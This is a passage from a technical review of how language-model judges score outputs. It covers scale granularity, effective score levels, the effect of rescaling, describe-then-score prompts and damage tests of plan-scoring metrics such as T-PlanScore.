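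Newer judges also favor round numbers. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 37 of the 101 possible scores, and Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B used 33 each. Multiples of five made up 99.6 percent of DeepSeek's scores, 95.9 percent of Qwen's and 74.7 percent of Nemotron's. Scores of 85, 75, 45 and 65 together made up 70.2 percent of DeepSeek's total.

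A more extreme case comes from the Thai bar exam, where examiners grade essays from 0 to 10 in half points, for 21 possible scores. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 26 models the official grading rules, a model answer and the same 15 essay answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every answer either 3.5 or 7.5. On the full set of 150 answers, it also gave a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem, though counting its scores would have. It seems to have read the essays properly and then sorted them into something like fail and pass. Claude 4.6 Opus, a larger model from the same company, used six different scores on the same 15 answers.

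### How many levels is a scale worth?

Counting distinct scores overstates how finely a judge measures, because a score it used once counts as much as one it used thousands of times. The count also depends on how many items there are. When Gondara and colleagues looked at a random third of their answers, DeepSeek's 37 distinct scores fell to about 28. They therefore calculate an effective number of levels:

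$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of items that received score *i*. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen items have the same score. If a judge used five scores equally often, the sum would be 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and $D_2$ would be 5.

Suppose a judge scores 40 percent of plans at 85, 30 percent at 75, 20 percent at 65 and 10 percent at 45. The squares of these shares sum to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of levels is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Even with a 0 to 100 scale, this judge separates plans slightly less well than one that uses four grades evenly.

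The same formula applies to the earlier results. In the GEMBA translation test, 60.6 percent of the scores GPT-4 gave without a reference translation were exactly 95. That score alone adds 0.606², or 0.367, to the sum, so the 0 to 100 scale had at most 2.7 effective levels there. Haiku's nine 3.5s and six 7.5s give 1.9 effective levels.

Gondara and colleagues also had their judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Each prompt had about four answers, so it was possible to check how often two or more tied for the top score.

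| Judge | Scale | Effective levels | Chance that two answers tie | Prompts with a tie for best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 24% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 to 100 | 7.0 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 30% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 to 100 | 9.9 | 10% | 40% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 26% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0 to 100 | 8.2 | 12% | 47% |

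The 0 to 100 scale has about 20 times as many levels as the 1 to 5 scale, but in use it effectively gave the judges only two to three times as many, which is still a real gain. The judges also agreed slightly more often with GPT-4's earlier scores about which answer was best. With ties broken at random, DeepSeek's top answer matched GPT-4's 60.7 percent of the time on the longer scale and 58.2 percent on the shorter one. The figures were 61.6 and 57.2 percent for Qwen, and 53.7 and 48.3 percent for Nemotron. Random selection would have matched 35.7 percent of the time. Because the comparison has no human ratings, it shows only agreement with an older judge.

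The choice of statistic can reverse this result, because versions of Kendall's tau treat ties differently. Tau-a divides by all pairs, so a pair that the judge ties adds nothing to the score but still counts in the divisor. Tau-b divides by a smaller number when the judge produces many ties. For DeepSeek, tau-a rises from 0.222 for accept or reject to 0.344 for the 1 to 5 scale and 0.384 for 0 to 100, while tau-b falls from 0.548 to 0.527 to 0.515. If the true order of three recipes from best to worst is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C, tau-b is 0.82 and tau-a is 0.67. Someone using that judge to find the best recipe would pick A only half the time. A study that reports only tau-b can therefore make a coarse scale look better than it is for choosing a winner.

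Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data for a small model. Across 66 trained models, data selected by score beat randomly selected data, but no scoring format clearly beat another. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate, so the 0 to 100 scale could still have a smaller advantage.

### Do finer scores agree better with people?

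A judge could use more levels without agreeing better with human ratings, because the extra distinctions might be noise. Stureborg and colleagues compared several scales on SummEval, the set of human-rated news summaries. With one score per summary, GPT-4's average Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.339 on a 1 to 5 scale, 0.428 on a 1 to 10 scale and 0.383 on a 1 to 100 scale. The 1 to 100 scale was the best of the three for coherence and the worst for fluency, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

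Search results show a similar leveling off. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to score how relevant documents were to a query, then sorted the documents by score. Averaged over ten test sets, the quality of the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.527 with two scoring levels, 0.558 with three, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. Five levels were enough for most of the improvement. On one set, Touché, quality fell with each increase in the number of levels, from 0.427 with two to 0.359 with eleven.

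Li and colleagues had twelve people and six models score all 150 items on each of the 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 scales. The people's sessions for the same task were about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. The table gives the ICC, a measure of absolute agreement, between the people's average scores and the models' average scores.

| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
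|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| Toxic text (ToxiGen) | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |

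Li and colleagues conclude that the 0 to 5 scale works best overall, but its lead over the 0 to 100 scale is only 0.013, and each task had just 25 items. When they reran Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures, its ICC on the 0 to 100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a spread about six times as large as that lead. The lead is an average over six models, though, which should vary less than a single model's result. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.816 and Mistral-7B 0.596.

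The study also doesn't show that five or six grades are enough, because raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. Li and colleagues were testing whether the size of the numbers matters. A difference in fineness would also be unlikely to explain the results, since the middle scale did worst overall.

The 0 to 100 scale did best on sentence similarity, where how close two sentences are in meaning has a fairly clear answer. Rating a plan is probably more like rating a summary or a chatbot answer, and agreement was much lower on those tasks with any scale. The longer scale also barely improved the six models' agreement with one another about summaries. Their reliability as a group was 0.573 on the 0 to 5 scale and 0.601 on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with 0.930 and 0.963 for people. Since people rated summaries consistently on the long scale, the scale itself doesn't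 explain the models' disagreement.

Even a single model wasn't fully consistent from one scale to another. After rescaling, the average ICC between a model's scores on the three scales was 0.949 for toxic text and 0.740 for chatbot answers. Mistral's ICC for chatbot answers was only 0.479. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so part of the inconsistency is variation between runs.

Two smaller findings favor short scales, but neither is strong. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse stored memories about their users, tried rubrics with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Three judges gave the same score 40.0 percent of the time with 5 points and 13.3 percent with 10. Exact agreement would fall on a longer scale even if the judges were equally good, because they have more scores to choose from. The spread of the three scores relative to the length of the scale is a fairer comparison,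 and it rose only from 0.073 to 0.088.

The other finding concerns the image prompts that CA-Score is based on. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote, without giving figures, that ShareGPT4V, one of their vision-language judges, did better with a five-grade scale than with a 100-point one. This is plausible because ShareGPT4V tended to give similar ratings whatever the prompt, but it is an early open model, and the footnote is weak evidence about current judges.

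### The range can change the score

A score of 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 are the same fraction, so researchers often rescale scores and compare them. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such comparisons are valid. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks, then scored its own answers on thirteen numerical ranges, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

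Moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale changed most benchmark averages by about a point, but on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the rescaled average fell from 97.4 to 93.3. Individual scores changed more than the averages did. About 11 percent of all scores shifted by more than 10 points out of 100, as did 24 percent of those on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. Rounding to the nearest of the six grades on the 0–5 scale can explain a shift of at most 10 points.

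Some of the other ranges were deliberately odd, and their results suggest that judges tend to give certain numbers and adjust them only partly to the range in the prompt. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0 to 58.5 percent of the answers. On the 0 to 5 scale it gave the maximum to 78.9 percent, so many of those 7.0s were probably equivalent to top marks, but 7.0 rescales to only 80 out of 100. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused much less trouble because the familiar number 2.0 is near its top.

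Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped. On a set of math problems, the share of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 range that were more than 10 points away from the 0 to 5 score dropped from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. On Arena-Hard, where "excellent" is harder to define, it dropped only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. T-PlanScore and CA-Score already define a score of 100, so they have some of this protection at the top of the scale.

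Kim and colleagues also compared judges by switching the scoring range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48. This moved 5.3 percent of scores by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and 12.7 percent for GPT-5.4, but 88.0 percent for Gemma-3-4B and 99.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models' scores generally changed less. MMPlanner's judges, GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, are older than all of these models, so their scores might also shift if the scale changed.

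The study measures how much the scores change, but it has no human ratings to show which range is more accurate. Because most answers are at the maximum, it also provides little evidence of how well any range separates mediocre plans from good ones.

### When a fine scale helps

A fine scale is most useful for choosing among several outputs for the same task, where every tie means a random choice. Even then, small differences in score are not very reliable. If nearly all of a judge's scores are multiples of five, it rarely gives an 82 or 83, so the difference between 80 and 85 is only one step on the scale it actually uses.

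Taking the probability-weighted mean can also break ties. It makes a short scale nearly continuous, and it was more accurate than the most likely score in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues. Averaging repeated scores can break ties too, but ten scores take ten calls instead of one. In the SummEval tests by Stureborg and colleagues, averaging ten scores raised GPT-4's correlation on the 1 to 5 scale from 0.339 to 0.397, slightly above the 0.383 of a single score out of 100. On the 1 to 10 scale, the ten-score average did worse than a single score (0.389 against 0.428), possibly because the single scores used a temperature of 0 and the averages a temperature of 1.

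When a single plan has to pass or fail, extra levels add little unless the rubric defines them. A cutoff of 70 on T-PlanScore falls between the anchors for 60 and 80, so the result depends on how the judge interprets the scores between them. Five clearly described grades would make the decision easier to check.

A fine scale matters least when scores are averaged over many items. If an otherwise perfect judge has to round every score to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, its typical error on one plan is about 7 points. When the plans vary widely in quality, these errors mostly cancel, and the average over 1,000 plans is off by about 0.2 points. Rounding does more damage when the plans are similar in quality. If one system's plans all deserve 80 and another's all deserve 86, every plan rounds to 75 and the difference disappears. A finer scale would preserve it, provided the judge really gives scores like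 80 and 86.

Neither a longer scale nor a larger sample removes leniency. If a judge scores every plan 10 points too high, the average will also be 10 points too high. Two systems can still be compared fairly if the error is the same for both, but only with the same judge, prompt and scale. Changing only the scale caused the 4-point drop on Arena-Hard, which in a table of results would look like a difference between two systems.

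## What does describing the image before scoring change?

In CA-Score, the judge describes each picture before grading it, which requires an extra model call per picture. The design is based on the idea that a judge grades more accurately after describing the picture.

A language model chooses each token in light of all the text before it. Once the judge has written "dry and crumbly", those words shift the probability of every score it might give. The texture was already in the image, but as words it is easier to compare with a recipe step that asks for a crumbly mixture. If *d* is a possible description and *s* a score, the probability of each score is

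$$p(s \mid \text{image}, \text{step}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{image}) \; p(s \mid d, \text{image}, \text{step})$$

The judge writes only one description per run, so a single score depends on that description. Suppose that 80 percent of its descriptions of a picture are sound and lead to a score of 90, while 20 percent contain a mistake that leads to a 60. The average over many runs is 84, but one run in five gives 60. Repeating only the scoring prompt doesn't help, because the faulty description is still in the conversation, so the judge has to describe the picture again.

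The description also helps a person work out why a score is wrong. If a good picture gets 40, they can read the description to see whether the judge misread the picture or graded it harshly. This isn't conclusive, because a judge that still has the image can base its score on something it didn't write down. A better check is to edit the description, rerun the second prompt and see whether the score changes.

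Tabassum and colleagues include the recipe step only in the second prompt, so the judge can't report a crumbly mixture just because the step calls for one. But without the step, the judge has no indication of which details matter and may use its 50 words to describe the table and the lighting. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by adapting the first prompt to the kind of text. The prompt requests objects and their quantities for texts about number, and the layout for texts about position, without revealing what the picture is supposed to show.

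### One picture, two descriptions

Take a picture that shows step 3 of the bread recipe correctly, with someone mixing butter into flour. An accurate description might be:

> A glass bowl on a wooden table holds flour mixed with small pieces of pale yellow butter. The mixture is dry and crumbly. A hand is working the butter into the flour with a fork.

Both the action and the result are there, so CA-Score's rubric supports a score near 100. Now suppose the judge describes the same picture like this:

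> A glass bowl on a wooden table holds smooth yellow dough. Two eggs lie beside the bowl, and a hand holds a fork. Light comes from a window on the left.

The description adds eggs that aren't in the picture, wrongly reports "smooth dough", and omits the mixing. Judged by this description, the picture shows some of the step but leaves out key parts, which matches the rubric's anchor for 60. The errors in the description therefore lower the picture's score by 40 points.

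Mistakes in the description can also raise a score. If the judge describes the failed picture of plain butter but invents a bowl of flour in the background, the picture seems to show part of the step. Omissions are harder to spot than inventions, because a description without flour reads the same whether the picture lacks flour or the judge missed it. MMPlanner used MiniGPT-4 as its judge, and Huang and colleagues list inaccurate image understanding and hallucination among MiniGPT-4's weaknesses.

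### Can the judge catch its own mistakes?

In CA-Score the image stays in the conversation, so the judge could still detect that there are no eggs. Such a correction is plausible, since in earlier work cited in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), a model invented objects in long captions but correctly answered "no" when asked directly whether they were present. But CA-Score's second prompt instructs the judge to use both the image and the description, without any instruction to check one against the other.

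*LLMScore* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to score an image without seeing it, working only from text produced by two vision models. One model writes a one-sentence caption of the whole image. The other lists the objects it finds, with a short description and a position for each. GPT-4 merges these into a single description, compares it with the text that the image should match, and gives a score from 1 to 100 with a short justification.

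Lu and colleagues compared LLMScore with human ratings of 2,400 generated images, each rated twice. On texts that pair two objects with two colors, such as "a red car and a white sheep", the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between LLMScore and people was 0.70 for images by Stable Diffusion and 0.72 for images by DALL·E 2. It fell to 0.30 on DrawBench, a more varied set of difficult texts. The experiment had no judge model that saw the images, so it doesn't show how much agreement with people is lost by scoring a description instead of the image.

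Lu and colleagues' results show that a description is of little use without a capable grader. They also compared GPT-4's descriptions with the texts using two older similarity measures. Averaged over the general-purpose test sets, rho was 0.15 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.04 with METEOR, compared with 0.36 when GPT-4 did the grading.

MJ1, the judge built by Kumar and colleagues, adds an explicit check. It compares two responses in five stages:

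1. It describes the images.
2. It extracts claims from each response.
3. It checks each claim against its own observations.
4. It evaluates both responses on a list of criteria.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

For the bread recipe, the claims might be that the bowl contains flour, that the butter is in small pieces and that the mixture is crumbly. A judge that had described only a block of butter would have to mark all three claims as unsupported before it could give a score. This prevents the judge from overlooking a missing ingredient, but an error in the description can still affect the score, because the judge checks the claims against the description rather than the image itself.

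Kumar and colleagues tested the five stages on an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They used 500 pairs of responses for each of two tasks from Multimodal RewardBench 2, where people had marked the better response in each pair. Compared with a baseline prompt that let the model reason freely before choosing, the structured prompt raised accuracy from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on image editing and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on visual reasoning. These gains are small for a sample of 500 pairs. If the two prompts led to different choices on a fifth of the pairs, the difference in accuracy would typically vary by about 2 points by chance alone.

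After training on about 70,000 examples, MJ1 reached 77.0 percent on the full benchmark, compared with 58.5 percent for the original model and 76.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. That gain reflects both the five stages and the training, so it is weaker evidence of how much describing first helps.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the untrained model either the wrong images or a blank gray square, and its accuracy fell close to chance in both cases. They then measured how often the model preferred the same response after the two responses switched places. It was least consistent with the wrong images, even less than with the blank square. They attribute this to the model describing the wrong scene accurately, so that its description conflicted with the claims. This fits the idea that descriptions influence the verdict, but the images changed along with the descriptions, so the test doesn't isolate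 the effect of either.

Another reason MJ1 describes the images first is that earlier studies found models pay less attention to an image as they write more text. This supports describing an image before a long analysis, but it doesn't explain why CA-Score's description should work better than an immediate score, because the judge would also write that score while the image still had a strong influence.

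### How much did scores improve?

The most direct evidence for CA-Score's design comes from the paper that introduced it, T2I-CompBench++. Huang and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 and ShareGPT4V score images with and without describing them first. The table gives Spearman's rho between these scores and human ratings.

| Kind of text | MiniGPT-4, no description | MiniGPT-4, description | ShareGPT4V, no description | ShareGPT4V, description |
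|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.162 | 0.415 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Shape | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.178 | 0.366 |
| Texture | 0.146 | 0.466 | 0.352 | 0.509 |
| Position (left, right, above) | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.184 | 0.318 |
| Depth (in front, behind) | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.161 | 0.319 |
| Number | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.340 | 0.489 |
| Interactions | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.180 | 0.362 |
| Complex scenes | 0.008 | 0.146 | 0.178 | 0.365 |

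Describing the image before scoring it gave better results in 15 of 16 comparisons. On average, rho rose from 0.11 to 0.22 for MiniGPT-4 and from 0.26 to 0.41 for ShareGPT4V. The one decline, for MiniGPT-4 on depth, could easily be chance, because with roughly 300 rated images per category, a correlation this low typically varies by about 0.06 from sample to sample.

Even with the description, MiniGPT-4 was a poor judge of most categories. Its rho was only 0.146 for complex scenes, a category for which CA-Score adapts the prompts.

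Describing the image first improved the ranking but made the scores only slightly less lenient. MiniGPT-4 gave Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of objects in given positions an average of 85 out of 100 without the description and 83 with it, while people gave them an average of 38.

GPT-4V received no description prompt, yet its rho for complex scenes was 0.594, far above ShareGPT4V's 0.365. A strong judge can therefore do fairly well without a separate description. It is unknown whether GPT-4V would have done better with one.

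### The rubric changed too

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the description, because the two versions also differed in other ways. The version with a description also had the anchored rubric. For relations and complex scenes, the version without a description only asked the judge to rate the overall alignment from 0 to 100, and didn't ask for an explanation in JSON. For color, shape and texture, the rule for combining scores also changed, from averaging the objects' scores to multiplying them.

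For ShareGPT4V on complex scenes, the comparison fills only two of the four cells needed:

| | No description | Description |
|---|---|---|
| **No anchors** | 0.178 | not tested |
| **Anchors** | not tested | 0.365 |

Either the anchors or the description alone might have given 0.36, in which case the other added nothing. The two may also work only in combination, for instance if the judge needs a description to apply the anchors. Tabassum and colleagues don't settle this for CA-Score, because they varied the judge model but kept the description.

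Other studies show that written criteria can improve accuracy without any description. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B score the two generated images in each pair separately. With a plain scoring prompt, the images tied in about 63 percent of pairs, and the judge was 58.0 percent accurate, counting each tie as half right. Replacing the prompt with 20 yes-or-no rules learned from 256 human preferences raised accuracy to 62.5 percent. The judge could write at most 16 tokens per rule, which left no room for a description. Part of the gain probably came from the new score, a weighted sum of the probabilities of "yes", which breaks ties. The rules also seem to matter, since rules from an earlier method reached only 59.1 percent with the same judge.

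More guidance doesn't always help, though. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) found that adding guidelines to the prompt tended to lower the correlation between several models' ratings of short stories and human ratings. The anchors in T2I-CompBench++ could therefore have produced much of the gain, none of it, or even a small loss that the description made up for.

An experiment to separate them would fill all four cells. The same judge would score the same images with and without the description, and with and without the anchors. The output format and the rule for combining scores would stay fixed. The effect of the description is then the average of two differences, one measured with anchors and one without:

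$$\text{effect} = \frac{(\rho_{\text{both}} - \rho_{\text{anchors}}) + (\rho_{\text{description}} - \rho_{\text{neither}})}{2}$$

If the two differences are far apart, the description's value depends on the rubric, and the average hides this.

A few extra conditions would show why a description helps or fails:

- **Irrelevant text:** replacing the description with 50 words about something else would test whether any additional text changes the scores.
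- **A person's description:** replacing the judge's description with a careful human one would show how much the judge's own mistakes cost.
- **No image at scoring:** removing the image before the second prompt would show how much the judge still relies on it.

The experiment should also report the mean absolute error, because rho doesn't measure leniency. With 300 images, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1. That many images is enough to confirm a gain as large as the one from 0.178 to 0.365, but detecting a difference of a few hundredths would require thousands.

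### Reasoning before a score in text judging

Researchers have more thoroughly tested how reasoning before scoring affects judges of text. The comparison is imperfect because a text judge doesn't have to turn an image into words, and because its reasoning applies the criteria, whereas CA-Score's description is written before the judge has seen the criteria.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate the SummEval news summaries with four kinds of output. They measured agreement with people by Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. Averaged over the four criteria, the results were:

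| What ChatGPT had to write | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Only a score | 0.35 |
| A free answer | 0.43 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.50 |
| An analysis, then a score | 0.52 |

Analyzing before scoring gave the best average, but explaining the score afterwards gave about 85 percent of the same gain, even though an explanation written after the score can't have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to people's. Most of the free answers were a single number, like the score-only answers, yet they agreed better with people, so the wording of the request made a difference even when the model wrote no reasoning.

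Huang and colleagues asked the image judges for an explanation only in the version with a description, so some of the improvement could have come from that request. But asking for an explanation may not always have this effect. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, it made almost no difference to the ratings.

Reasoning can also make scores worse, partly because it narrows the spread of possible scores. The table shows how often the four judges that Wang and colleagues tested on RewardBench gave the higher score to the better of two answers.

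| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without | Weighted mean, with reasoning | Weighted mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the weighted mean, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. The smaller gain is more relevant to CA-Score, which takes the score from the judge's text. When the judges picked the better of two answers directly, however, leaving out the reasoning lowered the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, from 69.7 to 48.8 percent on the same test, even with its probabilities taken into account. Comparing two answers in one step seems harder for a small model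 than scoring one answer.

These judges reasoned only briefly, when prompted, whereas newer models are trained to reason at length before answering. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models with this reasoning switched on and off. The models chose between two answers from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy from 60.1 to 78.8 percent on difficult chat questions and from 77.1 to 96.1 percent on reasoning problems. On ordinary chat questions, its accuracy was already 95.1 percent without reasoning and rose by only 1 point. Across all four categories, the gain was about 10.5 points, for less than twice the computation.

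In one category, safety, a rubric helped more than reasoning. The same model reached 87.7 percent with reasoning and 95.3 percent with a written rubric and no reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, since judging a refusal mostly means applying a specific policy. Reasoning also didn't make up for the smallest model's lack of ability. With 0.6 billion parameters, it stayed below 50 percent on difficult chat questions with or without reasoning.

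Larger models seem to depend less on written reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges were, without comparing them with people. When the judges had to judge hard questions without explaining their verdicts, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52 percent, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed stable or improved.

*Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar pattern among judges of images and text. Reasoning helped the smaller models follow detailed criteria. At around 30 billion parameters, it did not significantly improve InternVL3.5. It made Qwen3-VL better at judging answers to problems with a checkable solution, but slightly worse at judging open-ended answers. Scoring an illustrated recipe is closer to judging open-ended answers.

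The amount of text models write when reasoning also varies widely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that the average length across five leading models with reasoning switched on ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. A result for one model's reasoning mode may therefore not apply to another's.

Unlike MiniGPT-4, a judge that reasons by default can examine the image before it writes any visible text. For such a judge, a separate description may add little accuracy and may mainly be useful for showing people how the judge interpreted the image.

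## How well do language models score plans?

A high plan score could mean that the plan looks complete and well ordered, that it would work if someone followed it, or that whoever follows it will succeed. The judge can assess completeness and order from the text. It can't test the plan, so it has to infer from its training whether the plan would work. Whether someone succeeds in baking bread, for example, also depends on their skill, oven and ingredients, which the judge usually has no information about.

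A plan can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how models plan household tasks when some tools are missing and the user objects to others. GPT-5's plan for fixing a table lamp's damaged wiring had eight clear steps, including unplugging the lamp, tying a plastic bag over the plug, adding a warning label and storing everything in a box. Each step is possible and the order is sensible, but the lamp is still broken at the end. Three model judges gave the plan an average of 1.33 out of 5 for effectiveness, so judges can sometimes recognize a tidy plan that doesn't work. T-PlanScore's anchors don't cover this kind of failure.

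### MMPlanner's damage tests

Tabassum and colleagues tested T-PlanScore by damaging MMPlanner's own plans and checking whether the scores fell. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, because tasks such as fixing a leaky faucet require expertise and they considered expert ratings too expensive. GPT-3.5 and a second model each scored every version of the plans. The second model appears as LLaVA-1.5-13B in the paper's text but as LLaMA in its tables.

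In one test they deleted a growing share of the steps at random:

| Steps deleted | Recipes, GPT-3.5 | Recipes, second judge | WikiPlan, GPT-3.5 | WikiPlan, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.05 | 86.67 | 84.43 | 89.46 |
| 20% | 80.51 | 80.10 | 81.57 | 82.55 |
| 40% | 78.38 | 76.02 | 80.43 | 80.70 |
| 50% | 78.12 | 70.13 | 80.10 | 77.18 |
| 60% | 76.88 | 61.23 | 79.26 | 75.04 |
| 80% | 75.02 | 50.56 | 77.14 | 68.01 |

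The reference plans average about nine steps, so removing 80 percent of a plan that long leaves about two. The rubric gives 60 to a plan missing only "some important steps", but GPT-3.5 gave these shortened plans an average of 75 on recipes, only 7 points less than the full plans. The second judge, using the same rubric, took off 36 points, so the penalty depended heavily on the choice of judge.

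In the other test they shuffled the steps, deleted half of them, or did both:

| Damage | Recipes, GPT-3.5 | Recipes, second judge | WikiPlan, GPT-3.5 | WikiPlan, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.05 | 79.81 | 84.43 | 86.07 |
| Shuffled | 78.60 | 64.78 | 80.20 | 74.64 |
| Half deleted | 78.12 | 60.68 | 80.10 | 70.75 |
| Both | 77.50 | 55.80 | 78.10 | 66.34 |

Shuffling a recipe's steps can put the baking before the mixing, yet it lowered the score from GPT-3.5 by only 3.5 points, compared with 15 for the second judge. When half the steps had already been removed, shuffling the rest lowered the GPT-3.5 score by only another 0.6 points.

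The second judge's scores differ between the two tables. Its average for undamaged recipes is 86.67 in one and 79.81 in the other, and a third table, which compares planning systems, has 87.67. For recipes with half their steps deleted, the averages are 70.13 and 60.68. GPT-3.5's scores match throughout. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, because if the tests used all 1,000 recipes, and repeated scores for one recipe typically varied by 20 points, the average would vary by only about 0.6 points. A different model version, prompt or set of plans is more likely. Scores within one table can still be compared, but deleting half the steps lowers the average by 16.5 points in one table and 19.1 in the other.

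### What the falling scores show

On average, T-PlanScore moved in the right direction for every kind of damage, with both judges. It has an advantage over the older similarity measures when steps are out of order. Shuffling the recipe steps left METEOR at 0.15 and Sentence-BERT at 0.77. The advantage is less clear when steps are missing. Deleting half the steps cut METEOR from 0.15 to 0.09 on recipes, a larger proportional drop than T-PlanScore's, although Tabassum and colleagues describe the older measures as barely changing.

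An average over many plans is a poor guide to any single plan's score. Suppose that GPT-3.5's scores for full recipes and for recipes with 80 percent of their steps deleted both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. With averages 7 points apart, a randomly chosen shortened recipe would outscore a randomly chosen full one about 31 percent of the time. A cutoff of 70 would accept most of the shortened recipes. Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that plans with many deleted steps can still score high.

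The damage was also crude. In practice, a plan is more likely to have one wrong oven temperature, or one step too early, than to lack most of its steps. If a judge's score barely changes when 80 percent of a recipe is missing, there is little reason to expect the judge to detect a smaller error. A judge whose score changes a lot might still miss one.

GPT-3.5's scores may have depended more on detail than on completeness. It gave a baseline of brief step titles 73.85 on recipes and 62.53 on WikiPlan, and it scored MMPlanner's plans higher on both even with 80 percent of their steps removed. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the titles may have been too short to follow, but it means that a complete outline can score below two well-written steps. The second judge scored the titles higher on recipes (71.66 to 50.56) and the shortened MMPlanner plans higher on WikiPlan (68.01 to 55.20).

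This makes small differences between systems hard to interpret. On recipes, GPT-3.5 gave MMPlanner 82.05, an earlier illustrated-plan system called TIP 82.00, and plans written by GPT-3.5 itself 80.43. MMPlanner's lead of 1.6 points over GPT-3.5 is about what a recipe loses when a fifth of its steps disappear. The lead could reflect a real difference in quality that the judge compresses, or it could come from the wording. (The 6.8 percent improvement in textual planning that the paper's abstract reports matches the rise in Sentence-BERT similarity on recipes, from 0.73 to 0.78, rather than a difference in T-PlanScore.)

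Twenty-six participants compared illustrated plans from MMPlanner and TIP for 12 tasks, and more often chose MMPlanner's as the one that would accomplish the task. Their choices support MMPlanner, but they don't show whether a plan with a T-PlanScore of 85 is better than one with 75, because participants saw the pictures along with the text and chose between whole plans without rating them.

### Replacing one score with many questions

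A judge may do better with several narrow questions than with one broad one. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) had models turn research ideas into research plans and graded each plan with yes-or-no questions, which a model wrote from the published paper that had carried out the idea. For example, one paper studied whether a model's answers are still useful after a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. One question for that paper was whether the plan defines a measure of usefulness after a successful jailbreak. The score is the share of questions answered "yes", averaged over five sections of the plan.

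To test the judges, two annotators answered every question for 30 plans, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 88.4 percent of the questions, with a kappa of 0.77. In the table below, precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that the annotators confirmed, and recall is the share of the annotators' "yes" answers that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

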